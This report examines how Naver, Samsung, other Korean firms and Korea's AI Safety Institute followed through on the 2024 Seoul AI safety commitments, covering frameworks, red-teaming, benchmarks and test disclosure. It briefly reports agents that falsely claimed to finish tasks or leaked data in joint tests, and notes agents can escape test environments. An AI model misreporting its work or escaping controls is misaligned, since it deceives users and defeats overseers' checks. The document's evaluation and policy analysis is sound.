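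### Version 2.0

Version 2.0 of Naver's safety framework is dated 7 July 2026 (Naver, 2026), and the company presented it the next day at the AI Safety Seoul Forum in Gangnam. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that the first version appeared at the AI Seoul Summit, but Naver only signed the commitments there and published the framework in June 2024. Naver now calls the 2024 version a beta, but it did not use that label in the 2024 text or its press release.

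The new classification of risks starts from the people and organisations that Naver wants to protect, which are users, members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem". For each of these three groups, Naver wants to protect life and physical safety, protect economic value, and prevent unjust discrimination, which makes nine categories. For example, a shopping assistant that steers a customer into a fraudulent purchase would fall under users and economic value.

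Naver writes that these categories build on the misuse risks in the 2024 version. It does not explain why it dropped loss of control. It also no longer lists chemical and biological weapons, although the new categories could cover a service that helped someone make them, since that would endanger life and physical safety.

A new matrix sets the safety measures for each service. Its special domain covers areas where a service would count as high-impact AI under the AI Basic Act, the Korean framework law that took effect in January 2026. All other services belong to the general domain.

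| | High impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating safety afterwards | Establish suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain | Widely used services: establish suitable safety measures in advance | Narrowly used services: establish safety measures, then respond to problems after launch |

In the lower row of the matrix, Naver treats wide use and high impact as nearly the same, reasoning that a service's impact may change as more people use it. A widely used service with little effect on anyone has no obvious place in the matrix.

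More importantly, all four cells in 2026 lead to a launch with precautions, whereas in 2024 two of the four ended with Naver holding a system back, and one of those was an outright refusal. Naver writes that it evaluates whether each service meets the company's safety standards, which implies that a service could fail. It does not publish the standards or state what happens to a service that falls short.

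Naver strengthened the organisation behind the framework in March 2026 by setting up a dedicated AI Safety Center under its chief corporate responsibility officer. Teams that build services carry out the framework day to day. The center guides and trains them while remaining independent, alongside a risk management working group. The board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions. A revised consultation process, CHEC 2.0, is meant to take every service through the framework from planning to the period after launch. According to Lee, Naver used it on AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June 2026, at every stage from design to launch.

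### Naver's reasons for the change

Naver gives three reasons, and all three describe real changes in its business. The company has been building AI into its existing services under a strategy it calls On-Service AI, and the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. A language model that suggests a bad film does little harm, but the same error in medical advice or in purchases made for a customer could cause injury or serious financial loss. Evaluating the model alone would not distinguish these cases.

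The second reason is that services now combine several models, large and small, some from Naver and some from other companies. In 2024 a typical service sent every request to a single large model. Checking each model separately can miss a fault that arises only when one model passes its output to another. The compute rule is also harder to apply, since Naver may not know how much compute another developer used. The 2024 text covered systems Naver developed itself, and much of what its customers use may no longer fit that description.

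The third reason is the AI Basic Act. Once the law introduced a high-impact category, a Korean company with its own classification would have had to run two systems. Using the legal category also gives outsiders a definition that Naver did not write and cannot change.

Song Dae-seop, who leads AI safety policy at Naver, made the same case at the forum. Lee quotes him as saying that the task had grown from making one model safe to designing and running services for tens of millions of people. That probably better describes where Naver can do harm. The company is also no longer in the government's competition to build Korean AI models, and its customers are far more likely to suffer from a faulty shopping assistant than from a rogue HyperCLOVA X.

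These are good reasons for adding checks on services, but much weaker ones for dropping the checks on models. Naver could have kept the three-month cycle for its most capable models and added the new matrix to it. This would have meant little extra work if few or none of its models qualified. Naver's plans for agents are another reason to keep the checks on models. Version 2.0 ends by noting that AI services are starting to reason and act by themselves within limits that users set, and that Naver may have to define new risks as a result. People could lose control of a system that acts for them, and Naver removed its only category for that risk.

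### Both versions against the commitments

Neither version mentions the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Set beside the main promises, they compare as follows:

| What the companies promised | 2024 version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework focused on severe risks before the summit in France | Published in June 2024, with loss of control and misuse as its subject | Covers harm from services in general |
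| Assess frontier models over their whole life | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise | Evaluates services before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
| Set risk thresholds | None that an outsider could apply | None |
| Neither develop nor deploy a model whose risks stay too high | Rules against deployment only | No explicit rule against either |
| Give someone inside the company responsibility | Final decision with the board | Final decision with the board, plus a dedicated AI Safety Center |
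| Report publicly on how the company carries this out | No promise to publish results | Regular publications on activities and outcomes |

By these criteria, Naver met the deadline in 2024 and fulfilled part of the substance of its commitments. Version 2.0 of its framework is better on reporting and on responsibility within the company, but worse on everything specific to severe risks.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI. If none of Naver's models qualifies in 2026, the company owes no thresholds and no promise to stop, and a framework about services goes beyond what it signed. Naver could reasonably argue this but does not. In version 2.0, it describes its 2024 text as a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI models, and it never says that it has stopped building them.

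Naver has publicly explained, as the commitments require, why it shifted its focus to services. It has not explained why it left out loss of control. In that respect it did less than Anthropic, which explained why it gave up its promise to pause.

### The quarterly evaluations

If any of Naver's models counted as frontier AI, eight quarterly evaluations were due between June 2024 and the publication of version 2.0. Neither version contains results from any of them or a statement that they took place. The 2024 text did not require Naver to publish results.

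In version 2.0 of its framework, Naver writes that it regularly shares its safety activities and their outcomes, and it names a publication, the NAVER AI Safety Progress Report. That report is the first place to look for what became of the quarterly evaluations. It is unclear from the framework whether Naver carried out the evaluations and kept the results private, published the results elsewhere, or concluded that none of its models qualified.

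It is also unclear whether the old rules still apply. Version 2.0 is an update, which suggests that it replaces the beta, but Naver has not announced the end of the three-month cycle. The copy of the 2024 text on Naver's website lists the AI Safety Center as the document's manager. That center did not exist until March 2026, so Naver must have edited at least the title page since then. It may be keeping the old text as an archive copy or because the rules are still in force.

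Under the 2024 version, an outsider could have learned whether Naver was following its framework from a truthful answer to any of three questions: whether it had carried out an evaluation in the last three months, by what factor its newest model exceeded the previous one, and whether it had released a special-purpose model that needed strong safeguards. Under version 2.0, an outsider can usefully ask whether a high-impact service was assessed before launch, and the law gives that question some weight. But the framework no longer includes a date or number for judging how Naver treats the models themselves, and Naver no longer commits to never releasing any particular kind of model.

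### What the Korean government made of it

Korean officials were the natural people to ask about the change, since Naver is a Korean company. Lee's article on the launch quotes only Song, with no comment from MSIT or Korea AISI. One launch-day news story is weak evidence of what officials thought, and they may have responded later or in private.

In version 2.0, Naver names Korea AISI and the Telecommunications Technology Association, an industry standards body, among the Korean institutions it works with. Naver does not say whether Korea AISI has tested any Naver models or whether anyone there saw the new framework before publication. Naver also says it takes advice from independent outside experts on safety evaluations and important decisions, but does not name them.

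## Samsung and the Seoul AI Business Pledge

Samsung Electronics was the other Korean company among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It published a safety document in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, but presents it as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge instead. Four more Korean companies made that pledge without signing the commitments.

### What companies promised in the pledge

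Fourteen companies announced the pledge on 22 May 2024, and the American network firm Cisco joined them on 13 August, according to the copy of the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) in "The World and Japan" Database. Six of the fifteen are Korean: Naver, Samsung, Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app, the telecom operators KT and SK Telecom, and LG AI Research. Eight of the fifteen also signed the Commitments, including Naver and Samsung, the only Korean companies to do so.

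The companies group their promises under the summit's three goals of safety, innovation and inclusivity. On safety, they commit to internal policies for finding and evaluating risks, using their own test results while building a model, and responding to safety incidents. They also agree to consider outside evaluations "where appropriate", for instance by an AI safety institute in their home country. Their innovation promises cover investment, help for start-ups, training and internships. On inclusivity, they support wider access to computing power and data, and promise services for socially vulnerable people. The Korea Times quoted the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, as calling the pledge a voluntary commitment.

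Much of the pledge has no counterpart in the Commitments, and where the two overlap, on safety, the pledge is weaker. Its signatories do not single out severe risks, set thresholds or promise to hold back a dangerous model. They have no deadline and do not have to publish anything. If a developer found that its new model could copy itself to outside servers and hide that it had done so, the company would have to follow a procedure it had already published under the Commitments and, in the extreme case, abandon the model. Under the pledge alone, it would need an internal policy for evaluating the problem, but could then decide what to do.

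One sentence links the pledge to the Commitments. In it, the signatories "recognize" the Commitments, the G7's code of conduct and a United Nations resolution, and say they will work to ensure responsible development in line with all three. On a generous reading, LG AI Research and Kakao thus accepted the aims of the Commitments, but they never promised a framework or thresholds of their own, so they did not accept the duties.

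### Samsung's five pages

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* deals with on-device AI, which runs on a phone, television or appliance instead of a remote server. Samsung wants the framework to protect users' privacy, keep its systems reliable and reduce the risk from malicious attacks. Most of the document describes two processes.

One area is managing data and models. Staff plan what data they need and assess its quality and risks. They then monitor how they acquire, verify and register it, and keep track of it with data cards, which are short standard descriptions. For models, they fill in model cards, work through a checklist of safety principles and assess fairness, transparency and accountability.

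The other process is testing. Samsung runs each model through public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability. It also has a red team, which works in four phases:

- Planning: the team and the model's developers consider what threats the model might face, and set the goals and scope of the tests.
- Analysis and design: the team assesses the model's risks, chooses benchmarks and comparison models, and designs hostile tests.
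- Evaluation and testing: the team runs manual and automated attacks in an isolated environment and sends interim reports to the developers.
- Operation and maintenance: the developers choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or "selecting a more safe model to deploy", and the team plans a second assessment.

This is a reasonable quality procedure for consumer products. It corresponds much better to the pledge than to the Commitments:

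| What Samsung promised | Where | What its framework contains |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France | Commitments | Published in February 2025, but no severe risk named |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Commitments | None |
| Neither develop nor deploy a model whose risks stay too high | Commitments | No such rule; choosing a safer model is one possible remedy |
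| Identify and evaluate risks | Pledge | Benchmarks and red-teaming |
| Use internal test results throughout the model's life | Pledge | Reports to developers, remedies, second assessment |
| Consider outside evaluations, where appropriate | Pledge | None described |
| Monitor and respond to safety incidents | Pledge | Periodic re-evaluation, but no procedure for incidents |

In the last phase of red-teaming, Samsung's developers can remedy problems by picking a safer model, retraining, or doing something else. Picking a safer model in effect withholds the worse one, which is the closest Samsung comes to a condition for not deploying. But Samsung does not state what test result would rule out a release, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had followed its own rules.

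Samsung gives a little more detail in *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a web page it last updated on 26 June 2026. The page lists "dangerous information" among the risks Samsung checks generative AI for. Samsung does not explain the term, which could include instructions for making a weapon. An AI Governance Council, with members from the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research and the compliance staff, takes important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive.

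On the same page, Samsung says it attended the Bletchley Park summit and joined the pledge in Seoul. It says that in February 2025 it took part in the Paris summit and "fulfilled its commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge", partly by announcing the framework. Samsung does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

This account does not fit the texts. The pledge did not require companies to publish anything and had no connection with Paris. The Commitments contain both the duty to publish a safety framework and the deadline at the French summit, so Samsung seems to have credited its work to the wrong text. This may be a mix-up, since the two texts came a day apart and many of the same companies signed both. The attribution is also convenient for Samsung, because its document satisfies a good part of the pledge and very little of the Commitments. Someone who relied on the page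 would not learn that Samsung had promised to set thresholds.

### Whether Samsung has a frontier model to assess

Samsung can point out in its defence that the Commitments apply only to frontier AI, and that a model small enough to fit in a phone's memory cannot match the most advanced models of its day. If Samsung builds nothing bigger, the Commitments do not require it to set thresholds, and its framework for on-device AI goes beyond what it agreed to.

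This is a good argument for the models the framework covers, since testing a photo editor for its ability to escape human control would be pointless. But Samsung does not make the argument in either document, and readers have to infer it from the term "on-device". A company without a frontier model could say so in one sentence and add what would change that, such as training a model above a certain size. The argument also fails for any large models Samsung trains for its own servers, which the framework does not cover.

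The definition of frontier AI is also a poor guide to danger because it depends on how a model compares with its rivals, and a model can help someone make a toxin even if its rivals are more capable. Developers keep getting more ability out of small models, so a phone could one day run a model that is dangerous but still far behind the best. The company that released it could not monitor offline use or easily recall the model, so it would have to find the danger before release, which is the purpose of a threshold. This risk is probably remote for a phone assistant in 2026.

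It is harder to explain why Samsung signed. The definition was already in the text in May 2024. If Samsung knew then that none of its models would qualify, it gave up nothing by joining a group of sixteen prominent companies, and the two host governments gained a famous signatory. The Korea Times reported that Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, told the summit by video that minimising misuse had to be "a global conversation". The on-device defence may excuse Samsung from setting thresholds, but the company should still explain why it set none.

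### The four companies that signed only the pledge

LG AI Research has a better claim than Samsung to be near the frontier. Its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) cites a November 2025 Microsoft analysis that put LG's EXAONE 4.0 model 5.9 months behind GPT-5, then the leader. In January 2026, LG AI Research released K-EXAONE, a much larger model whose weights anyone can download. *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (Choi, Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts the computation for its pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, at 1.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Several open-weight models from China and the United States still scored higher, but LG AI Research was clearly trying to catch up with the most advanced models.

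LG AI Research also went further than the other three companies in addressing severe risks. It drew up a list of 226 risks in four domains: 55 concern universal human values, 75 social safety, 60 Korean sensitivities such as distorted history or relations with North Korea, and 36 future risks. It gives loss of control over AI as an example of a future risk, and puts instructions for making explosives or toxic substances under universal human values. Each risk has five criteria, and an answer that violates even one counts as inappropriate. Red teams from inside and outside the company attack the model, for instance by leading up to a harmful request over several turns, and developers use the weaknesses the teams find to train it.

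LG AI Research then built its own benchmark, KGC-Safety, from the same list, with 2,260 test items and at least ten for each risk. K-EXAONE scored 96.1, ahead of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with 92.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 with 73.0. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* also gives results on WildJailbreak, a public benchmark of harmful prompts, where gpt-oss-120b scored 98.2 and K-EXAONE 89.9. The public benchmark is probably the fairer comparison, because the company had trained its model against the same list of risks it used to write its own test.

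Both benchmarks measure whether a model gives bad answers, so they can show whether it refuses to explain how to evade human oversight, but not whether it would evade oversight itself when working as an agent. Where LG AI Research presents the scores, it does not say how low a score would have kept K-EXAONE from release. It does have a firm rule that no AI project may move to its next stage until the team has completed an ethical impact assessment, but the rule does not set a level of risk at which a project must stop. In 2025 these assessments covered about 60 projects and found 219 potential risks, 60% of which concerned data.

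KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025, revised March 2026) sorts risks into eleven categories. One of them, weaponization, covers firearms, cyberattacks, sabotage of infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No category covers loss of control. KT studied OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one of the frameworks in METR's index, and concluded that a list of risks should take severity into account.

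KT rates the severity of each model answer from 0 to 3, where 0 is safe and anything higher is unsafe. Evaluators calculate the share of safe answers, and separately check that the model does not refuse harmless questions. This measures how often a model gives someone dangerous text, which is useful for a chatbot. A risk threshold in the sense of the Commitments would instead concern how much the model could help a determined attacker, including one who had got round its refusals. KT's red teams do test for such workarounds, and score the results from 0 to 7. In GSMA's *Advancing Responsible AI*, an interview for the mobile operators' association, KT's Soonmin Bae explained that before release each product team has to nominate a responsible AI officer and go through an impact assessment and a safety evaluation.

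Kakao announced its AI Safety Initiative in October 2024. The initiative combines ethical principles, a repeated cycle of identifying, assessing and responding to risks, and three levels of internal decision-making, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*. The article mentions negligence and mistakes as sources of risk, but not weapons or loss of control. In 2026 Kakao tested its small Kanana-2 models for harmfulness and bias, among other things, on a Korean benchmark it had built with the university KAIST and the Telecommunications Technology Association in an MSIT project, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*.

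SK Telecom has concentrated on staff conduct and service reviews. It wrote an AI code of conduct into its company regulations, and all employees pledged to follow it. In September 2025 it opened an internal portal where the team behind a service answers more than 60 checklist questions before the AI governance team and a red team review the result, according to Asia Economy's *"Enhancing Trust in AI Services"... SK Telecom Launches 'AI Governance Portal'*. It is unclear whether SK Telecom has dealt with severe risks, because tests for weapons knowledge would more likely appear in the technical reports on its models than in news reports about a checklist.

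Three of the four companies connect this work to the AI Basic Act. KT designed its method partly by analysing the law. LG AI Research plans to rebuild its impact assessment in response to the Korean and European laws. On 22 January 2026, the day the law took effect, SK Telecom began an internal campaign to explain the new rules, according to Digital Today's *SKT launches Good AI internal campaign to share AI Framework Act details*. The law probably influenced them more than the pledge did, although they might have done much of this without either.

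### What the ministry did with the pledge

MSIT Minister Lee Jong-ho announced the pledge on stage with the companies' representatives, according to Asia Economy's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. Cisco joined in August, so the pledge stayed open to new signatories for at least a few months.

Korea AISI, which MSIT oversees, later planned to work with some of the same companies. In January 2025 its director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would build a system for managing AI risks that year with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao, among others. He also said in Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director* that the institute would evaluate AI services but keep the results confidential. This matches the companies' promise to consider evaluations by a national safety institute. However, Kim did not present the work as a follow-up to the pledge,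 and the public cannot use confidential results to judge whether a company kept its promise.

It is unclear whether MSIT ever asked the signatories what they had done under the pledge, or invited more Korean companies to sign the Commitments. MSIT could have done either in private. LG AI Research would have been an obvious candidate, since it was trying to catch up with the most advanced models and releasing the weights of its own models.

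## The AI Safety Institute that Korea promised

President Yoon promised an AI Safety Institute on 21 May 2024, and it opened on 27 November in Pangyo, a technology district just south of Seoul. It is the most visible of the promises the Korean government kept. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the institute's staff tested 42 AI models that developers had already released. The public has seen results for only one of them by name.

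The science minister had already promised after Bletchley to consider research institutes for AI safety, and Britain, the United States and Japan had institutes by the time of the Seoul meeting. According to 유, 노 and colleagues, of the Software Policy & Research Institute in South Korea, the Korean government made its own plan official at the summit. The ministry called the institute's opening a follow-up to the summit, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Korea AISI's *AISI Career* still cites the Seoul Declaration to job applicants.

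### A unit of ETRI without regulatory powers

Korea AISI belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research institute under MSIT. Korea AISI's home page lists three divisions, one for policy and outside cooperation, one for evaluating AI, and one for developing technology to make AI safer. According to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy*, the policy work includes studying foreign rules, responding to national security risks, advising on safety, and supporting a subcommittee of the National AI Committee, a government advisory body.

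The institute opened with eight people from ETRI and intended to grow to about 30. Searches found no headcount for late 2026, so it is unclear whether it reached that size. They also found no budget for any year.

Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, has directed the institute since it opened. Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership* credits him with more than 30 years of work on security and digital ethics, and with contributing to the AI Basic Act. That law took effect in January 2026, giving the institute a legal basis about 14 months after it opened. The Act allows but does not require the science minister to run an AI safety institute. It gives the institute tasks such as analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries, but no power to inspect companies or block releases.

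Kim has said from the start that the institute is not a regulator, though he has explained its role in different ways. At the opening he said that it would support Korean AI companies by reducing risks that could hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body". He also told reporters that he had talked to European officials about regulatory exemptions for Korean firms that comply with Korean law. In a ZDNet Korea interview in November 2026, shortly before the institute's second anniversary, he put more emphasis on evidence. He said that the institute does not license or stop releases. It assesses the risks, and companies and the government use its findings to decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function.

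A good argument for this arrangement is that companies have less to fear from testers who cannot fine them, and may show them more. But an institute that exists partly to help Korean companies compete also has a reason to keep quiet when one of their models does badly, and it cannot force companies to cooperate.

Companies have been closely involved with the institute since it opened. At the opening ceremony, a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research institutes signed a memorandum on joint research, policymaking and evaluation. The consortium includes Naver, KT, Kakao, Seoul National University, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and Korea University.

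The consortium contributed to the Korean edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the state of the science led by Yoshua Bengio. According to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026), institute staff translated the report and added examples of Korean law and technology from consortium members. The Korean edition came out in March 2026, more than a year after the original, when the next edition was already available in English. Korea AISI plans to translate that edition too.

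The institute also issues a quarterly forecast of trends in AI safety. Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026) announced the third. Analysts took keywords from major news reports between November 2025 and January 2026 and calculated which were most connected to the others. "Regulation" came first on two of their three measures. They concluded that AI safety was moving from voluntary promises to formal governance, and a group of experts then outlined three possible futures. The method measures what journalists write about, which is a weak guide to what AI systems can do. The AI Basic Act also took effect in the last weeks of that period, which may have raised the word's ranking.

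### What the institute tests for

Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* commits the institute to defining the AI risks that need intensive management at the national level. Its two examples, help with chemical or biological weapons and escape from human oversight, are the same ones the ministers gave in Seoul. Korea AISI kept loss of control on its list, while Naver dropped it from its framework in 2026.

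It is harder to tell how much of the testing deals with these two risks. Electronic Times reporters who visited the institute for an October 2026 article described tests of the latest Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and the autonomous behaviour of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by running programs and using outside services. The agent tests come closest to loss of control. Weapons would fall under national security, but the skills listed on the institute's careers page do not include chemistry or biology. They include experience with safety-critical software, nuclear systems, healthcare and attacks on language models. Kim told ZDNet Korea that specialist firms should take over evaluations in particular fields, such as dangerous chemicals.

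The institute has published details of two kinds of test. The older kind uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. On 29 December 2025 the ministry announced the country's first safety evaluation of an AI model, which it had carried out on Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 with the institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association. Kakao's model scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Edaily distinguishes this evaluation from a later test, published in August 2026, that Kakao ran on its own models.

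Kanana Essence is a small model, and the two foreign models in the test were about the same size. Llama 3.1 was also more than a year old, since other governments' testers had used a version of it in November 2024. Kim says the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean, so a test mostly in Korean would probably have favoured Kakao. The comparison may help a Korean business choose a chatbot, but it gives almost no information about severe risks, because none of the three models was close to the most capable of its day.

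The newer method gives an agent a task and records what it does. In the first half of 2026, Korea AISI and its Singaporean counterpart tested whether agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to email an invoice to one customer, and the agent sends it with the whole customer list attached. The agent would pass a test of task performance because the invoice arrived, but it would seriously fail a test of data handling.

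The two institutes found many cases in which agents did the task well but handled the data unsafely, ZDNet Korea reported in June 2026. Some agents also claimed to have finished a job without running the tool it required. These findings are more useful than the Kanana scores because companies are starting to give agents access to their files and accounts, and a good performance score could mislead them. However, the institutes called the models A, B and C, so buyers can't tell which ones to avoid.

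Kim wants to take this approach further. For cyberattacks, he argues, testers should go beyond separate security puzzles and check whether a model can find a weakness, break into a system and reach a goal. Such tests take longer and need repeating, so they use more computing power. An agent can also escape from the test environment. The institute has therefore asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, with equipment and tools that Korean companies could share. As of November 2026, the government had not granted the request.

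### Testing with the company's permission

In August 2026 the ministry confirmed that Korea AISI had never tested a model before its release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). Korea had no law or procedure for developers to hand over unreleased models for inspection. Testers can download open-weight models and use commercial ones as customers, but they can get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

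If testers find before a new model's release that it is good at breaking into company networks, the developer can still add safeguards or withhold it. A finding made after release mainly helps people defend themselves, and a developer that has published the weights cannot take them back.

Kim said the main task still ahead was getting access to models. He told ZDNet Korea that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate something, and that it would have to win access through diplomacy and rules as well as by improving its skills. In the same interview he counted testing before use among the institute's achievements, citing the safety evaluation of the state-funded AI model programme and tests before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI to use. These examples don't necessarily contradict the ministry. Checking a system before an organisation starts using it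 can be quite different from checking a model before its developer releases it, and some of the work may have come after August.

The American government was much further along. By August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were taking part in pre-release tests run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. On 4 August the White House discussed with developers a plan to give government testers up to 30 days with closed models that pose significant national security risks. Money Today presents the American tests as compulsory, but it gives details only of companies taking part and of a proposal. The ministry did not answer when the newspaper asked whether Korea would introduce something similar.

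All five developers, or their parent companies, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but their home government is the United States, so Korea should not expect the same access to OpenAI's models. The fair comparison is with Naver and Samsung, the two signatories whose home government is Korea. If the institute had tested no unreleased model by August 2026, then neither company had submitted one, although Naver had belonged to the consortium from the beginning. The commitments left both companies free to refuse, since they provided for a home government's involvement only "as appropriate".

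Kakao, which had signed only the weaker Seoul AI Business Pledge, was the first Korean company to publicly agree to regular tests before release. Under an agreement of 28 September 2026, which Newspim reported the next day, Kakao supplies its models and agents and the infrastructure for testing them, while Korea AISI runs the tests and improves the methods. They will first test language models, both before and after deployment, then agents and models that also handle images or sound. In a third stage, they will build testing tools together.

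This is probably the best example so far of Korea promoting outside evaluation of models developed at home, as the ministers promised in Seoul. But it depends entirely on Kakao's goodwill. The two sides will review the results together and negotiate how much to publish, so Kakao has a say in what the public learns.

### From secrecy to partial disclosure

From its opening until June 2026, the institute kept most of its evaluation results private, as Kim had said it would. In May 2026 it published a list of the 42 models it had tested, with the names of the tests but no data. On 15 June it posted the detailed report on the agent tests with Singapore. ZDNet Korea reported four days later that the institute had decided to disclose its results gradually.

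| What Korea AISI tested | When it became public | Model names | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakao's Kanana, beside Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 | December 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| 42 Korean and foreign models | May 2026 | Yes | No |
| AI agents and data leaks, with Singapore | June 2026 | No | Yes |

Only the Kanana evaluation included both names and results. In August the ministry still cited it as the institute's published evaluation of a commercial model, and searches found no named results after that.

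Kim plans to publish as much as possible of future evaluations, but the new policy has a large exception, because the company concerned can refuse. He may also leave out a model's name if the company asks. A company has a strong reason to refuse when its results are bad, so over time the published results would make AI models look safer than they are. Kakao's result was favourable. The exception is hardest to justify for open-weight models, since the institute can download and test them without anyone's permission, and a university that did the same would publish what it found.

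The institute has reasons to keep some test results secret. Detailed results on hacking or chemical weapons could help an attacker choose a model. A company that expected bad publicity might also refuse to share its next model before release, when tests are most useful. If the institute had to choose, early access would be more useful than publishing results, but in roughly its first 20 months it neither got early access nor published results.

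People in the industry suggested a different motive to ZDNet Korea. They thought the institute was reluctant to reveal the gap between global technology companies' models and Korean ones, including those in the state-funded programme. This is speculation, but MSIT does have a conflict of interest, because it runs that programme and also oversees the institute that tests its models.

The ministry defended its record to Money Today by saying that governments have very rarely evaluated commercial models and published the results. By its count, Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the European Union, Canada, France and Australia had not done so at all. The same article describes a British test that is hard to reconcile with this count. Before OpenAI released its latest model, the British institute tested it on a simulated company network,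 where an attack took 32 stages, and published a report. The model completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and the testers estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. The report shows that a named model can do something dangerous, whereas the Kanana results show that a small model did better than two older ones.

### The international network and its joint tests

The original promise included a place for Korea in the international network of AI safety institutes, which Yoon had mentioned in the same speech. Kim attended the network's launch in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, a week before Korea AISI opened. Undated slides by Korea AISI list ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members divided the work into three tracks covering the risks of AI-generated content,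 the testing of AI systems and the assessment of risks from advanced AI.

The United States chaired the network at first. After the change of American administration and the Paris summit of February 2025, the members had still not agreed on a leader by July, according to the slides. Korea AISI has kept "Safety" in its name, but the British institute replaced the word with "Security" in February 2025, and the network later dropped it when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

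The joint tests continued through all this. The United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led them, and Korea's slides describe three rounds:

- In the first, testers gave Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, school-level mathematics problems, reading comprehension questions and a multilingual test of general knowledge. They found that testing across languages was possible but that they needed to use the same methods.
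- In the second, they tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages for harmful answers and hacking skills. Scoring turned out to depend on the judgement of the person doing it, translations were imperfect, and automatic scoring had limits.
- For the third, planned for April to July 2025, they wanted to begin by deciding which risks mattered most and how an attacker would behave. The candidate topics were harm and bias across cultures, cybersecurity, and agents.

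*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists South Korea among the participants in an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise. The testing tools that Korea's slides mention, Moonshot and Inspect, came from Singapore and Britain.

Even so, Korea's follow-through looks strongest here. The ministers in Seoul had asked for tests that take account of different languages and cultures. At the opening, Kim announced that Korea would join Japan and Singapore in studying why models answer the same question differently in different languages. Multilingual tests with both countries followed, then the agent study with Singapore in 2026. Kim now hopes foreign authorities will accept Korean results so companies don't have to repeat similar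 tests in every country. The second round showed how difficult that will be, because officials in one country have little reason to rely on another country's score if two competent scorers disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

### Agreements with foreign developers

In spring 2026 Korea reached agreements with three of the leading developers, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. In April the ministry and Google DeepMind agreed to discuss safety frameworks and testing methods. On 17 June Korea AISI and OpenAI agreed to share methods for evaluating high-risk fields and to use the institute's Korean-language test data to check OpenAI's models for false statements and unsafe answers. The ministry's agreement with Anthropic followed a day later and covers cybersecurity, attempts to make autonomous agents misbehave, and tests for misuse in Korean.

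The institute can offer these companies Korean-language data, and Korean testers probably understand how the models behave in Korean better than the companies do. None of the three agreements, as ZDNet Korea described them, commits a company to giving access to a model before its release. Seven weeks after the last agreement, the ministry confirmed that no pre-release test had taken place.

*The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* names the same three companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among those that had worked with the British institute much earlier to test their most advanced models. The British institute tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse and autonomous agents, which is close to the list that Electronic Times gave for Korea. The main difference is in access, and size may be part of the reason. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* put its technical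 team at more than 30 researchers just before the Seoul summit in May 2024, which was more than Korea planned to employ in its whole institute. The British institute had also released Inspect, the testing tool that the network went on to use, and announced an office in San Francisco, close to the main developers.

Searches found no current budget or headcount for the British institute either, so the gap may have changed since. Britain also had a year's head start, and its success with the American companies does not prove that Korea would have done as well with more money.

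### Too small and too secretive

Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes the institute as a global hub representing the Asia-Pacific region. Some Korean observers have questioned what it does, which ZDNet Korea attributed largely to its caution about publishing results. The institute also did little to inform readers abroad. In February 2026, its English press list had five entries, the newest from December 2024.

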